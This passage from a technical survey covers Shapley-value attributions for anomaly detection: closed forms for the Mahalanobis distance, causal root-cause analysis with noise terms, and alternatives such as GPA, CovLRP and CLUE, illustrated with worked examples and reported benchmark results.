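The shortcut works well in the three-sensor example. With a very small penalty on ordinary squared distance, searching separately for every coalition takes seven searches and gives attributions of 11.4, 5.3 and 5.3, the same as Takeishi's conditional game. The shortcut takes four searches and gives 10.6, 5.7 and 5.7. On a medical dataset with nine features, it reduced the average time per case from 278 seconds to 7 for one detector, with almost no change in how well the attributions found an altered feature.

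However, the average of several normal points may not be normal. If holding the pump's flow fixed leads the search to full load and holding its power fixed leads it to idle, the shortcut fills in values halfway between the two. This brings back the problem with the fixed reference.

The method works with any score whose gradient the software can at least approximate, including the scores of autoencoders and most probability models. An isolation forest's score changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide the search. The 2023 paper recommends combining several attribution methods, since none performed best in every test, and warns that nothing guarantees a correct interpretation.

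### A closed form for the Mahalanobis distance

For the squared Mahalanobis distance, a fixed reference has a large advantage: the Shapley values have a simple formula. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, replace each missing feature by its mean. Let δ_j = x_j − μ_j be the deviation of feature j from its mean, and let ω_jk be the entries of the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹. Missing features have a deviation of zero and drop out, which leaves:

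v(S) = Σ over j, k ∈ S of δ_j δ_k ω_jk

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser derive the Shapley values by averaging the marginal contributions. A shorter proof uses linearity and symmetry, as in the proof of Shapley's theorem. The payoff is a sum of two kinds of terms:

- The term δ_k² ω_kk appears whenever feature k is known, so k gets all of it.
- The term 2 δ_j δ_k ω_jk appears only when j and k are both known, so each gets half.

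Adding up feature k's shares gives:

φ_k = δ_k × Σ over j of ω_jk δ_j = δ_k × [Σ⁻¹(x − μ)]_k

Each feature's attribution is its deviation from the mean multiplied by its entry in the vector Σ⁻¹(x − μ). Calculating the Mahalanobis distance already produces this vector, so the explanation takes almost no extra computation.

Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a case at (1, 3). The inverse covariance matrix has 1/0.36 ≈ 2.78 on the diagonal and −0.8/0.36 ≈ −2.22 elsewhere. The calculation is:

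| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deviation from the mean | 1 | 3 | |
| Entry in Σ⁻¹(x − μ) | (1 − 2.4)/0.36 = −3.89 | (3 − 0.8)/0.36 = 6.11 | |
| Attribution | −3.89 | 18.33 | 14.44 |

Feature 1 gets a negative share because its deviation makes feature 2's value less surprising. If feature 1 were at its mean, the squared distance would be 25. Its actual value of 1 deviates in the direction the correlation predicts, which reduces the squared distance to 14.44. Feature 1 therefore contributes −10.56 when it joins feature 2 and 2.78 when it joins the empty coalition, for an average of −3.89.

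A negative share doesn't mean that the feature's value is normal. Given that feature 2 is 3, one would expect feature 1 to be 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so a value of 1 is 2.3 standard deviations too low. The general formula can be written to show this:

φ_k = (deviation from the mean) × (deviation from the value predicted by the other features) / (variance of k given the other features)

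A feature's share is thus negative whenever its value lies between its mean and the value that the other features predict.

The formula also gives zero attribution to any feature at its mean, however unlikely that value is given the other features. Suppose both sensors should read 2, but the first is stuck at 0, its mean. The squared distance is 11.1, enough to raise an alarm at the 99 per cent level, and the formula attributes all of it to the second sensor, which is working correctly.

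Replacing missing features by their means gives the same distance as analysing the known features on their own only if the known features are uncorrelated with the missing ones, though Mayrhofer and Filzmoser say the two distances are the same. In the example at (1, 3), feature 1 on its own has a squared distance of 1, but replacing feature 2 by its mean gives 2.78. The distance is larger because the features are correlated, so the mean of one is an unusual value when the other is far from its own mean.

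They also calculate interactions between features. The interaction between j and k is 2 δ_j δ_k ω_jk. It is −13.33 at (1, 3), where each deviation makes the other less unusual, and +4.44 at (1, −1), where each makes the other more unusual. Interactions among three or more features are zero because the squared distance contains only terms for single features and pairs.

### A local reference point

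Mayrhofer and Filzmoser recognize that the mean can be a poor reference for finding faulty values, and propose two algorithms. The Shapley Cell Detector repeatedly moves the features with the highest attributions towards their means until the case is no longer an outlier. The Multivariate Outlier Explainer uses a local reference point instead of the mean. At first, each feature's reference is the value predicted from all the other features. As the algorithm flags features as faulty, it stops using them to predict the rest.

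Their example has five features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlations of 0.9, and a case at (0, 1, 2, 2.2, 2.5):

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Attribution with the mean as reference | 0 | −5.07 | 9.87 | 15.26 | 24.84 |
| Local reference point | 2.19 | 2.19 | 2.27 | 2.13 | 2.04 |
| Attribution with the local reference | 34.89 | 7.07 | −0.86 | 1.28 | 4.88 |

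The first algorithm flags features 3, 4 and 5, which are furthest from their means. The second flags features 1 and 2, which disagree with the other three. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser point out that nobody knows which values in this example are wrong. If faults are rare, two low readings are a simpler explanation than three high ones.

The local attributions add up to 47.26, the squared distance from the new reference. They therefore explain a different score from the one that set off the alarm, which was 44.90, the squared distance from the mean.

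The two algorithms also differ on car data from the website of the television programme *Top Gear*. The Bugatti Veyron and the Pagani Huayra are both expensive sports cars, but the Bugatti weighs 1,990 kilograms and the Pagani only 1,350. With the local reference, weight contributes a lot to the Pagani's score but not to the Bugatti's. The interaction between weight and price is also high for the Pagani, which means that the car is unexpectedly light for its price. For another car, both algorithms gave the largest share to acceleration, which the dataset listed as 0, clearly an error.

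### Data in rows and columns

Many measurements form a grid, such as the levels of five pollutants in each of 24 hours. Treating all 120 cells as separate features would mean estimating 7,260 variances and covariances. *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (Mayrhofer, Radojičić and Filzmoser, 2024) assumes that the covariance between two cells is the product of a row part and a column part. In this example, that leaves 315 entries to estimate, 15 for the pollutants and 300 for the hours.

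They estimate these from the subset of cases that vary least, because extreme cases would otherwise inflate the covariances and make themselves look normal. The closed form still applies. If D is the matrix of deviations from the mean, the attribution to the cell in row i and column j is:

φ_ij = D_ij × [ Σ_row⁻¹ D Σ_col⁻¹ ]_ij

An analyst can also treat whole rows or columns as the players. Because the squared distance contains only terms for single cells and pairs of cells, the attribution of a row or column is the sum of its cells' attributions. The analyst can identify which pollutant was unusual, at which hour, or both, without running a new calculation.

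*Highly robust factored principal component analysis for matrix-valued outlier accommodation* (2025) uses these attributions with a form of PCA designed for matrices. The model has its own indicator of outliers, but that indicator may fail if the data violate the model's assumptions. The paper therefore uses the squared Mahalanobis distance as a more general score and explains it with the matrix Shapley values.

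### Testing each sensor for a fault

An engineer may want to know whether each sensor is anomalous, as well as how the score divides among the sensors. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) study a test that decides whether a sensor is anomalous from its Shapley value, with payoffs based on a classifier's output. They prove that, when the sensors are independent, a test using a single fixed term of the Shapley formula has the same probability of error and requires less computation.

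Averaging over coalitions was harmful for some pairs of dependent sensors. Only the second sensor was anomalous, but as the anomaly grew, the probability that the test that averaged over coalitions also flagged the first sensor approached 1. This probability stayed reasonably small for the test based on a single term.

The Mahalanobis formula shows how a fault can spread in this way, although it belongs to a different game. If two sensors have a correlation of 0.8, and the healthy one reads −1 while the faulty one reads 10, their attributions are 25 and 300. The ranking is correct, but a test that flags every sensor with an attribution above 10 would flag both. The healthy sensor's attribution also grows with the fault, because the correlation implies a higher expected reading for it.

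*Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (2026) extends the analysis to optimal classifiers. The two tests are again equivalent for independent sensors. For certain pairs of strongly correlated, normally distributed sensors, the Shapley test is strictly worse or strictly better than the single-term test, depending on the sign of the correlation. An engineer would therefore need to know how the sensors depend on each other before choosing a test to locate faults.

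## The view that causes should share the score

Correlations between readings don't show which reading influenced which, and someone repairing a fault needs to know. Suppose a website uses a database. Let X1 be the database's delay and X2 the website's delay, each measured from its average. Two quite different systems can produce the same data:

- The database's delay varies on its own with variance 1, and the website's delay equals the database's delay plus independent noise with variance 1.
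- The website's delay varies on its own with variance 2, and the database's delay equals half the website's delay plus independent noise with variance 1/2. This might happen if heavy traffic on the website slows the database.

If the noise is normal, the delays in both systems have variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1, so we can't tell the systems apart from any amount of normal data. One day the delays are 3 and 3.5, and the website's delay sets off an alarm. We would naturally suspect the database in the first system, but in the second its delay has no effect on the website.

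A feature attribution that uses only the data and the score must give the same answer for both systems. Unconditional sampling puts all the blame on X2 because the score depends only on X2. This is misleading in the first system, while conditional sampling is misleading in the second because it gives X1 some of the blame. Takeishi and Kawahara, who designed the search-based game for anomaly scores, concede that rigorous localisation needs a causal model.

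Some researchers therefore divide the score among causal mechanisms instead of features. A mechanism is the process that sets a variable's value, given its direct causes. A root cause is a variable whose own mechanism malfunctioned, not one that passed on a problem from another variable.

### Noise terms as players

The main method comes from Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*. It starts with a causal graph, whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and a structural equation for each variable:

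X_j = f_j(direct causes of X_j, N_j)

The noise term N_j stands for everything else that affects X_j. Substituting the equations into one another expresses the target variable as a function of the noise terms alone, and these are the players. If a slow database delays the website, the method attributes that delay to the database's noise term and attributes only the delay the website added to the website's noise term.

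The score is minus the log probability of an event at least as extreme as the one observed:

S(x) = −ln P( τ(X) ≥ τ(x) )

Here τ can be any existing anomaly score, such as the output of an isolation forest or the distance from the mean. This puts different detectors on one scale, where 4.6 nats always means a one-in-a-hundred event.

To evaluate a coalition C, the software keeps the actual values of the noise terms in C and redraws the others from their normal distributions. The payoff is the log probability that the target is still at least as extreme:

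v(C) = ln P( τ(X) ≥ τ(x), with only the noise terms in C fixed )

If all the noise terms are fixed, the event is certain and the payoff is 0. If none are, the payoff is −S(x), so the attributions add up to the score. Because the noise terms are independent, conditional and unconditional sampling are the same, and redrawing them never creates a combination that the equations rule out.

In the first system above, X1 = N1 and X2 = X1 + N2, so the delays of 3 and 3.5 imply noise values of 3 and 0.5. Let τ be the absolute value of X2. Since X2 averages zero, this defines the same event as the z-score (distance from the mean in standard deviations) that Budhathoki and colleagues use in their experiments. The payoffs are:

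| Noise terms that keep their values | Probability of an equally extreme X2 | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0133 | −4.32 |
| N1 = 3 | 0.3085 | −1.18 |
| N2 = 0.5 | 0.0014 | −6.58 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

The score to be shared is 4.32 nats. N1 adds 3.14 when it joins the empty coalition and 6.58 when it joins N2, so its share is the average, 4.86. N2 adds −2.27 and 1.18, so its share is −0.55. N2 raised the delay from 3 to 3.5, but its share is negative because 0.5 is a small value for this noise term, and a random draw would have been more likely to help produce an outlier. In the second system, the website's delay has no causes among the variables, so its own noise term gets the whole 4.32.

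The method gives rarer causes a larger share of the score. As Budhathoki and colleagues put it, something that happens every week can't explain a sudden crash in the Dow Jones index. If an event requires several independent conditions, each condition's share is −ln p, where p is the probability of that condition. A condition that holds half the time gets 0.69 nats, and one that holds once in a thousand cases gets 6.91.

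However, the shares may not reflect how much each cause added to the reading. Let Y = 10·X + N, where X and N are both standard normal and both equal 3. Then Y is 33, and X supplies 30 of it. If only values of 33 or more count as equally extreme, X and N still get equal shares of 3.79 nats. This is because if one is redrawn while the other stays at 3, it has to reach 3 again, which is equally likely for both.

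Budhathoki and colleagues point out in an appendix that the size of this model's coefficient makes no difference, although an algebra error makes the two shares look unequal for most noise values. They suggest that people intuitively treat a slightly smaller outlier as the same event. Lowering the threshold from 33 to 30 changes the shares to about 5.8 for X and 0.8 for N. They left this adjustment out of the method because it would add another parameter to choose, and they expect the problem to become smaller in larger graphs.

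### Recovering the noise

Nobody observes the noise terms, so the method has to work them out from the readings. This requires three assumptions:

1. The causal graph is known and stays the same during the anomaly.
2. Each variable has a known structural equation, and the noise terms are independent of one another.
3. Each equation can be inverted, so that a variable's value and the values of its direct causes determine its noise term.

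Additive noise satisfies the third assumption because the noise is the observed value minus the predicted one. An equation such as X2 = max(X1, N2) violates it, because when X1 is larger, N2 could have been any value below X1.

Budhathoki and colleagues argue that the independence assumption can be relaxed. If an unobserved common cause affects several noise terms, redrawing those terms still breaks its influence, provided that the equations are correct. But correct equations are difficult to learn from data that the common cause has distorted.

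The method also doesn't distinguish a faulty variable from a faulty connection between two variables. If the website suddenly takes twice as long to pass on each database delay, the method attributes the excess to the website's noise term, whether the website or the connection is at fault. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) gives the connections their own noise terms, so that they can share the score too.

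Equations learned from normal data may also be wrong in the extreme conditions that matter. *MATERO-RCA* (2026), which uses a different causal method on industrial faults, traces seven of nine errors to conditions that were rare or absent in normal training data. In those seven cases, the method found the true causes but added a downstream variable to account for effects it couldn't reproduce. In *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025), Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues instead check whether a suspected cause has an abnormal value and whether giving it a usual value would have fixed the target. Usual values keep the calculation closer to the training data.

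### Simulated graphs and river flows

Budhathoki and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 random causal graphs with linear equations. They fitted the equations to 2,000 normal cases per graph, then created outliers by setting between one and five noise terms to 3 to 5 standard deviations. On average, the Shapley values ranked the disturbed variables better than z-scores did. Deleting 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the arrows before fitting made the Shapley rankings worse, but no worse than those by z-score.

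The simulations favored the method because the true equations were linear and the software assumed linear equations. The researchers warn that there is no reason to expect sensible results if the assumed form of the equations is completely wrong. They also ranked the true causes by their coefficients, although their appendix shows that the shares don't always follow the coefficients.

Their real-world example concerns four days of extreme flow in March 2019 at a measuring station in England, just below where three rivers meet. Weather affects all three rivers and would have biased a regression, so the researchers chose the equation themselves, setting the flow at the station equal to the sum of the three upstream flows plus noise. The Shapley values attributed the extreme flows almost entirely to the upstream rivers. This result is sensible, but the equation made any other result unlikely.

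### When the equations are unknown

Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2024) accept this definition of a root cause in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, but they call its reliance on the full set of equations a severe bottleneck. In an early version of the paper, they attribute the problem to the Shapley step.

How causes share the score can depend on the equation for Y, even when data on X and Y can't reveal which equation is right. Let X and N be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and consider two possible equations. In the first, Y equals N. In the second, Y is 1 exactly when X and N differ. Both make Y a fair coin flip that is independent of X, so data on X and Y can't distinguish them. If X and Y are both 1, the score of Y is ln 2, or 0.69. The first equation gives all of it to N, while the second gives X and N 0.35 each, because fixing either one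 alone leaves Y undetermined.

The two equations agree if the players arrive in causal order, with causes before effects. X then adds nothing and N adds 0.69 under either equation. Orchard and colleagues prove in general that contributions in causal order depend only on conditional probabilities, which can be estimated from data. A Shapley value also averages over orders in which effects come before causes, and only those orders require the exact equations. Orchard and colleagues see no need for the average because they want to find one dominant root cause, not divide the score fairly. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) describes a separate approach that keeps the noise terms but replaces the Shapley step with integrated gradients.

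Even conditional probabilities are hard to estimate for extreme values, so Orchard and colleagues propose two methods that use only the tail-probability score of each variable by itself. Both methods rely on the result that an anomaly rarely causes a much stronger one. If a cause has a score of 5 and the mechanism linking it to its effect is working normally, the probability that the effect scores 10 or more is at most e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent. The result requires a condition that the researchers show is likely to hold approximately.

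Smooth Traversal uses the causal graph and picks the variable whose score rises most above the scores of its direct causes. Score Ordering needs no graph and picks the variables with the highest scores. The guarantees assume a single root cause and a graph with at most one route between any two variables, even when the direction of the arrows is ignored.

*Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019), the forerunner of the noise-term method, gives an example in which Score Ordering and Smooth Traversal disagree. In it, Y = X + N, where X and N are both standard normal and take the values 2 and 1. With both tails counted, X scores 3.09 and Y scores 3.38, so Score Ordering picks Y. But Y was quite normal given X, since a noise value of 1 or more occurs 16 per cent of the time. Smooth Traversal correctly picks X, because the score rises by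 only 0.29 from X to Y.

### Tests on cloud services

In simulations with 50 variables, Orchard and colleagues found that the noise-term Shapley method did about as well as Smooth Traversal and an older traversal algorithm. The older algorithm looks for an abnormal variable that has no abnormal direct causes and is connected to the target by a path of abnormal variables leading to it. Both traversal algorithms need only the graph, whereas the Shapley method was also given the equations.

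They also used PetShop, a dataset with 68 deliberately introduced performance problems in a cloud application. The table shows how often each method's top choice was the true cause, for problems with delay (latency) and with failed requests (availability):

| Traffic and problem | Older traversal | Noise-term Shapley | Correlation | Score Ordering | Smooth Traversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
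| Low, latency | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Low, availability | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| High, latency | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| High, availability | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Temporal, latency | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Temporal, availability | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

A correlation method that didn't use the graph beat the Shapley method in every row. The Shapley method did better when it could return three candidate causes. Under high traffic, it then found 86 per cent of the causes of latency problems but still none of the causes of availability problems. The data have many missing values, few samples and some variables that hardly vary, so the fitted equations were probably poor. These results count against using the method on such a system, even if its definition of a root cause is correct.

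Other studies of cloud services give reason for caution. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) includes a study by Pham, Ha and Zhang of nine methods for learning causal graphs and 21 for diagnosing failures. It warns that performance on synthetic data may not carry over to real systems. In *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?*, Buljić (2026) compared neural networks that use the graph of services with an otherwise identical network that doesn't. With the graph, a measure of how highly the true cause ranked improved by only 0.003, well within chance. These networks don't calculate Shapley values, and Buljić found that inconsistent column names in the benchmark had silently set some measurements to zero in most cases of one dataset. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a graph will help in practice.

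### A robot and a lever

With a reinforcement learning agent, the analyst can run the policy on any input, but the inputs may still affect one another. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, studied this with a robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. They compared KernelSHAP with causal SHAP, a method by Heskes and colleagues that keeps the features as players but changes the payoff:

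v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The "do" means that someone sets the known features to their values. Missing features that depend on the known ones change accordingly, but the causes of the known ones do not. Suppose X2 always copies X1. If the model uses only X2, causal SHAP gives X1 half the credit, because setting X1 changes X2. If the model uses only X1, X2 gets nothing. Conditional sampling would split the credit in both cases.

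The agent observed eight features: three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the hand to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its outputs moved the three joints and opened or closed the gripper. The researchers gave causal SHAP an ordering with the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper and distances, and finally the lever's current angle. They compared the explanations at three moments, when the real robot was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever.

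KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the distances, which received over half of the total attribution for three of the four outputs during the pull. Causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles, which determine where the hand is. Remman and colleagues prefer this because the agent controls the joints and needs their positions. But the network may rely more directly on the distances, as KernelSHAP's attributions suggest. An engineer would use KernelSHAP to check which inputs the network uses and causal SHAP to learn how moving a joint would affect the agent's decision.

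At the moment of grasping, causal SHAP also gave the lever's current angle the least credit of all the features. The researchers found this curious, because the robot needs the lever's position to grasp it. They think some of the credit went to features earlier in the ordering.

The researchers also had to specify relationships they knew to be doubtful, because the software could not treat the target angle as independent of everything else, or let the joints and gripper both affect the lever without the joints also affecting the gripper. Both methods gave the target angle similar attributions, so its position in the ordering probably did little harm. The researchers judged the explanations by intuition, and three moments are too few to show that causal SHAP is generally better.

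### Where the causal graph comes from

The obvious objection to all these methods is that analysts seldom have a causal graph, let alone the equations. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve this problem, but reply that saying what caused an outlier seems to require some causal knowledge. The two systems with identical data support this view.

Engineers often know part of the causal graph. For example, they know that water flows downstream, and a cloud application records which service calls which. Reversing the arrows in that record gives an approximate causal graph of delays, because a slow database delays the services that call it. Orchard and colleagues used this approximation for PetShop, where the older traversal algorithm did reasonably well with it but the Shapley method did not. So a rough graph may be useful even when the equations fitted to it are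 not.

Another reply is to learn the graph from data, as *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) does before calculating Shapley values. Its simulations show that the Shapley step may miss a disturbance that is smaller than the ordinary noise, or one in a variable that doesn't affect the target. Missing the latter is hardly a failure, since such a variable doesn't cause the target's outlier.

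Anomalies can provide evidence about which of two variables causes the other. Orchard and colleagues consider two variables with scores of 10 and 5. If the first causes the second, one broken mechanism can explain both values. If the second causes the first, each mechanism must have produced an event with a probability of at most 0.7 per cent, so the first direction is more plausible. For the delays of 3 and 3.5, the same reasoning only weakly favours the database as the cause, because the scores are closer together, at 5.91 and 4.32.

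Possible root causes can also be narrowed down without a graph. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda, 2025) shows how to do this for linear systems that may contain feedback loops, if the disturbance is strong and spreads according to the system's usual equations. The shortlist contains the true root causes, plus any of their direct causes that are in a feedback loop with them. An engineer would still have to inspect everything on the list, and the method does not divide the score.

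## The view that another method serves better

Some researchers would replace the Shapley formula, mostly with methods that don't need a causal graph. They argue that an operator facing an anomaly or an uncertain prediction would learn less from a score divided among the features than from, for example, a change that would make the case normal or a table of how the features interact.

### Deviations from a prediction

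Suppose a model predicts a building's energy use, f(x), from the temperature, humidity and other readings, and a large gap between f(x) and the metered use y counts as an anomaly. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, prove that the Shapley values of this gap don't depend on y. The payoff is:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ] − y

Adding feature i to S changes the expected prediction but not the meter reading y, so y cancels from every marginal contribution. The attributions are therefore the same whether the reading matches the prediction or is ten times as large.

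A longer companion paper, *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023), proves the same for LIME and for integrated gradients, which averages the slope of f along a line from a baseline input to the case. Switching between these methods therefore doesn't help.

The proof assumes that the values that replace missing features don't depend on y. Idé and Abe call their Shapley values conditional, but their formula draws the missing features' values from their overall distribution. If an analyst drew those values conditional on both y and the known features, y would no longer cancel.

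A simpler reply is to change the payoff. If the payoff is the squared gap, (f(x) − y)², expanding the square and using linearity gives:

φ_i = φ_i(f²) − 2y × φ_i(f)

The attribution now depends on y unless φ_i(f) is zero, but it may still not explain the anomaly. Suppose f = x1 + x2, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the case is (2, 0), so the prediction is 2. The attribution is −1 for x2 and 3 − 4y for x1. The prediction is off by 4 both when y is −2 and when y is 6, yet x1's attribution is 11 in the first case and −21 in the second. They differ because SHAP compares the case with average inputs. When y is 6, the average prediction of 0 would have been even further off, so x1 reduces the error and its attribution is negative. Both attributions are then negative, which doesn't explain to an operator why the error is so large.

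Idé and Abe instead look for a change δ in the inputs that would make the observed y normal. Their method, generative perturbation analysis (GPA), has four steps:

1. Assume that small changes are more likely than large ones, and add a penalty that sets minor changes to exactly zero.
2. Assume that y equals f(x + δ) plus noise of uncertain variance, which allows for occasional large errors.
3. Search for the most probable δ, using slopes of f estimated by running the model on nearby inputs.
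4. For each feature, hold the other changes at their best values and calculate how probable different changes to this feature are.

The last step shows how uncertain each attribution is. Unlike SHAP, GPA needs no training data. Its search resembles Takeishi and Kawahara's search for a normal point near an anomaly, but GPA reports the change instead of using it to calculate Shapley values.

Idé and Abe test GPA on f = 2 cos(πx1) cos(πx2) at the point (1/2, 0), where the prediction is 0. An observed y of 1 or −1 is anomalous, and 0 is normal. They report the results in the first two rows below. The other two rows apply different Shapley payoffs to the same function, with inputs spread evenly over whole cycles and, in the last row, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each cell gives the values for x1 and x2:

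| | y = 1 | y = −1 | y = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change found by GPA | −1/6, 0 | 1/6, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley values of the gap | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley values of the squared gap | −1.5, 0.5 | −1.5, 0.5 | −1.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values of the surprise, −ln p(y given x_S) | 10.2, 0.1 | 10.2, 0.1 | −2.0, 0.5 |

Squaring the gap doesn't help here because φ_i(f) is zero for both features, which removes the term containing y. The surprise, however, separates the anomalies from the normal case and identifies x1. This is the advantage of LossSHAP. It requires the true outcome, but the analyst already has that for an anomaly of this kind.

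Idé and Abe's theorem is therefore correct for the plain gap, but their broader conclusion that Shapley values are unsuitable for explaining anomalies is too strong. The theorem also doesn't cover the scores of autoencoders or isolation forests, which have no separate y. GPA still has two advantages over the surprise payoff, because it shows which way x1 would have to move and doesn't require a distribution of y for every coalition.

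On medical data, the difference was smaller. One diabetes patient's disease had progressed much less than the patient's measurements suggested. GPA lowered the patient's body mass index by 0.81 and a blood measurement by 0.55, in standardised units. All the other methods also ranked these two features highest, but the Shapley value for body mass index was positive simply because the prediction was above average.

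Idé and Abe also compared the methods on five outliers from each of three datasets. On average, the Shapley values recovered 67 to 100 per cent of the features that GPA ranked in its top quarter, but their signs agreed with GPA's only 62 to 69 per cent of the time. These figures measure agreement with GPA, so they don't show which method was right.

GPA can also attribute an anomaly to the wrong input. If f = x1 + x2 and the prediction is 2 too high, the smallest correction lowers both features by about 1, even if only one sensor is faulty. If the meter that measures y is faulty, GPA still changes the inputs.

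### Disagreement within an ensemble

In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) argue that the variance of an ensemble's predictions depends mainly on products of features' effects, which a list of single-feature attributions can't show.

Let r_mi be the attribution of feature i in ensemble member m, and suppose that each member's attributions add up to its prediction y_m. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so:

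Var(y_m) = Var( Σ_i r_mi ) = Σ_i Σ_j Cov( r_mi, r_mj )

Bley and colleagues compute the variances and covariances across the members and use the whole table of covariances as the explanation. If the r_mi are SHAP values, they add up to a member's prediction minus its average prediction, so the table explains the variance of that difference.

Suppose an ensemble has two members, with attributions (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both predict 0, so the variance of the prediction is zero. Each feature's attribution has a variance of 1, and the covariance between them is −1, so the table adds up to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. The two members give each feature opposite attributions, but these differences cancel in the prediction. The average attributions would not show this, because both are zero.

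A full table is hard to read with many features, so Bley and colleagues offer two summaries. One keeps only each feature's own variance, which gives 1 and 1 in the example. The other also splits each covariance equally between its two features, which gives 0 and 0.

In a simple case, the Shapley formula splits the covariances equally. For an ensemble of linear models in which missing features are set to zero, the variance payoff is the sum of the covariances between all known features. This has the same form as the squared Mahalanobis distance, so by the same proof each feature gets its own variance plus half of each term it shares with another feature. Shapley values of the variance therefore include second-order effects, but combine them into one number per feature.

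To compare methods, Bley and colleagues removed features in order of importance and measured how quickly the uncertainty fell. They did this for the 100 most uncertain test cases in each of seven datasets. Their main version, CovLRP, gets each member's attributions from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction back through a network and divides it among the units at each layer. The table shows average scores, where lower is better:

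| | Ten separately trained networks | Monte Carlo dropout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CovLRP, variances only | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, covariances split equally | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP applied directly to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Sampled Shapley values of the variance | 0.303 | 0.438 |

Both CovLRP and LRP without covariances beat the Shapley values on average, so much of CovLRP's advantage comes from LRP. When Bley and colleagues used the cruder method of multiplying each input by the slope of the prediction, and split the covariances equally, the score for separately trained networks was 0.343, worse than the Shapley values' score. Shapley values also had the best score for separately trained networks on one of the seven datasets, 0.357 against 0.375, although Bley and colleagues describe the variances-only version of CovLRP as systematically better than the alternatives.

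Bley and colleagues' case rests on second-order effects, so it is also odd that the best summary leaves out the interactions. They suggest that interactions become unreliable as more features are removed. But variances alone can't show that a feature reduces uncertainty, and in the two-member example they would indicate two sources of uncertainty even though the prediction has none.

In another experiment, Bley and colleagues trained an ensemble to classify photographs of faces as male or female, after removing pictures with eyeglasses. CovLRP attributed much of the ensemble's uncertainty to the eyeglasses, and less after further training on the removed pictures. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested the 100 pictures whose uncertainty had fallen most, which favoured the expected result. They also didn't compute Shapley values for the same pictures.

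The full table was more useful for German electricity prices during a storm in February 2020. It showed a strong interaction between high renewable output and low demand around midnight. The researchers therefore suspected that the difference between demand and renewable output was driving the uncertainty, and over the whole month uncertainty was indeed higher when this difference was low. Separate shares for demand and renewable output would not have shown that the combination mattered.

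### A nearby input with less uncertainty

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, look for a small change to the input that would make the model more certain. CLUE, short for Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations, searches for an input x′ that minimises:

H(y given x′) + d(x′, x)

Here H is the uncertainty, measured by the entropy or the standard deviation, and d penalises distance from the original input x. Changing an image's pixels directly can make a model certain by adding what looks like random noise. CLUE therefore searches only among inputs that a generative model, trained to produce realistic data, can create.

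One model explained with CLUE predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. It was uncertain about a woman over 45 who was charged with a felony and had one prior conviction. According to CLUE, the model would be more certain if she had no prior convictions and faced a lesser charge. It would also be more certain about a man between 25 and 45 with her original charge and record.

A Shapley attribution of 0.2 nats to her prior conviction would mean that the conviction raised the uncertainty relative to the average defendant. It wouldn't show whether another conviction would make the model more or less certain. CLUE shows the effect of a specific change, but if the change involves two features, it doesn't show how much each one matters. CLUE can also point to something absent, such as a missing stroke in a handwritten digit.

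Antorán and colleagues tested whether CLUE helps people predict a model's uncertainty. Each question showed one case about which the model was uncertain and one about which it was certain, and asked whether the model would be certain about a third. Ten graduate students in machine learning answered 18 questions for each way of choosing the certain example. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

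| Source of the certain example | All questions | Model certain about the third case | Model uncertain about the third case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLUE | 82.2 | 71.0 | 96.3 |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2 | 38.0 | 92.5 |
| Chosen at random | 61.7 | 31.0 | 100 |
| One step along the slope of the uncertainty | 52.8 | 20.9 | 92.5 |

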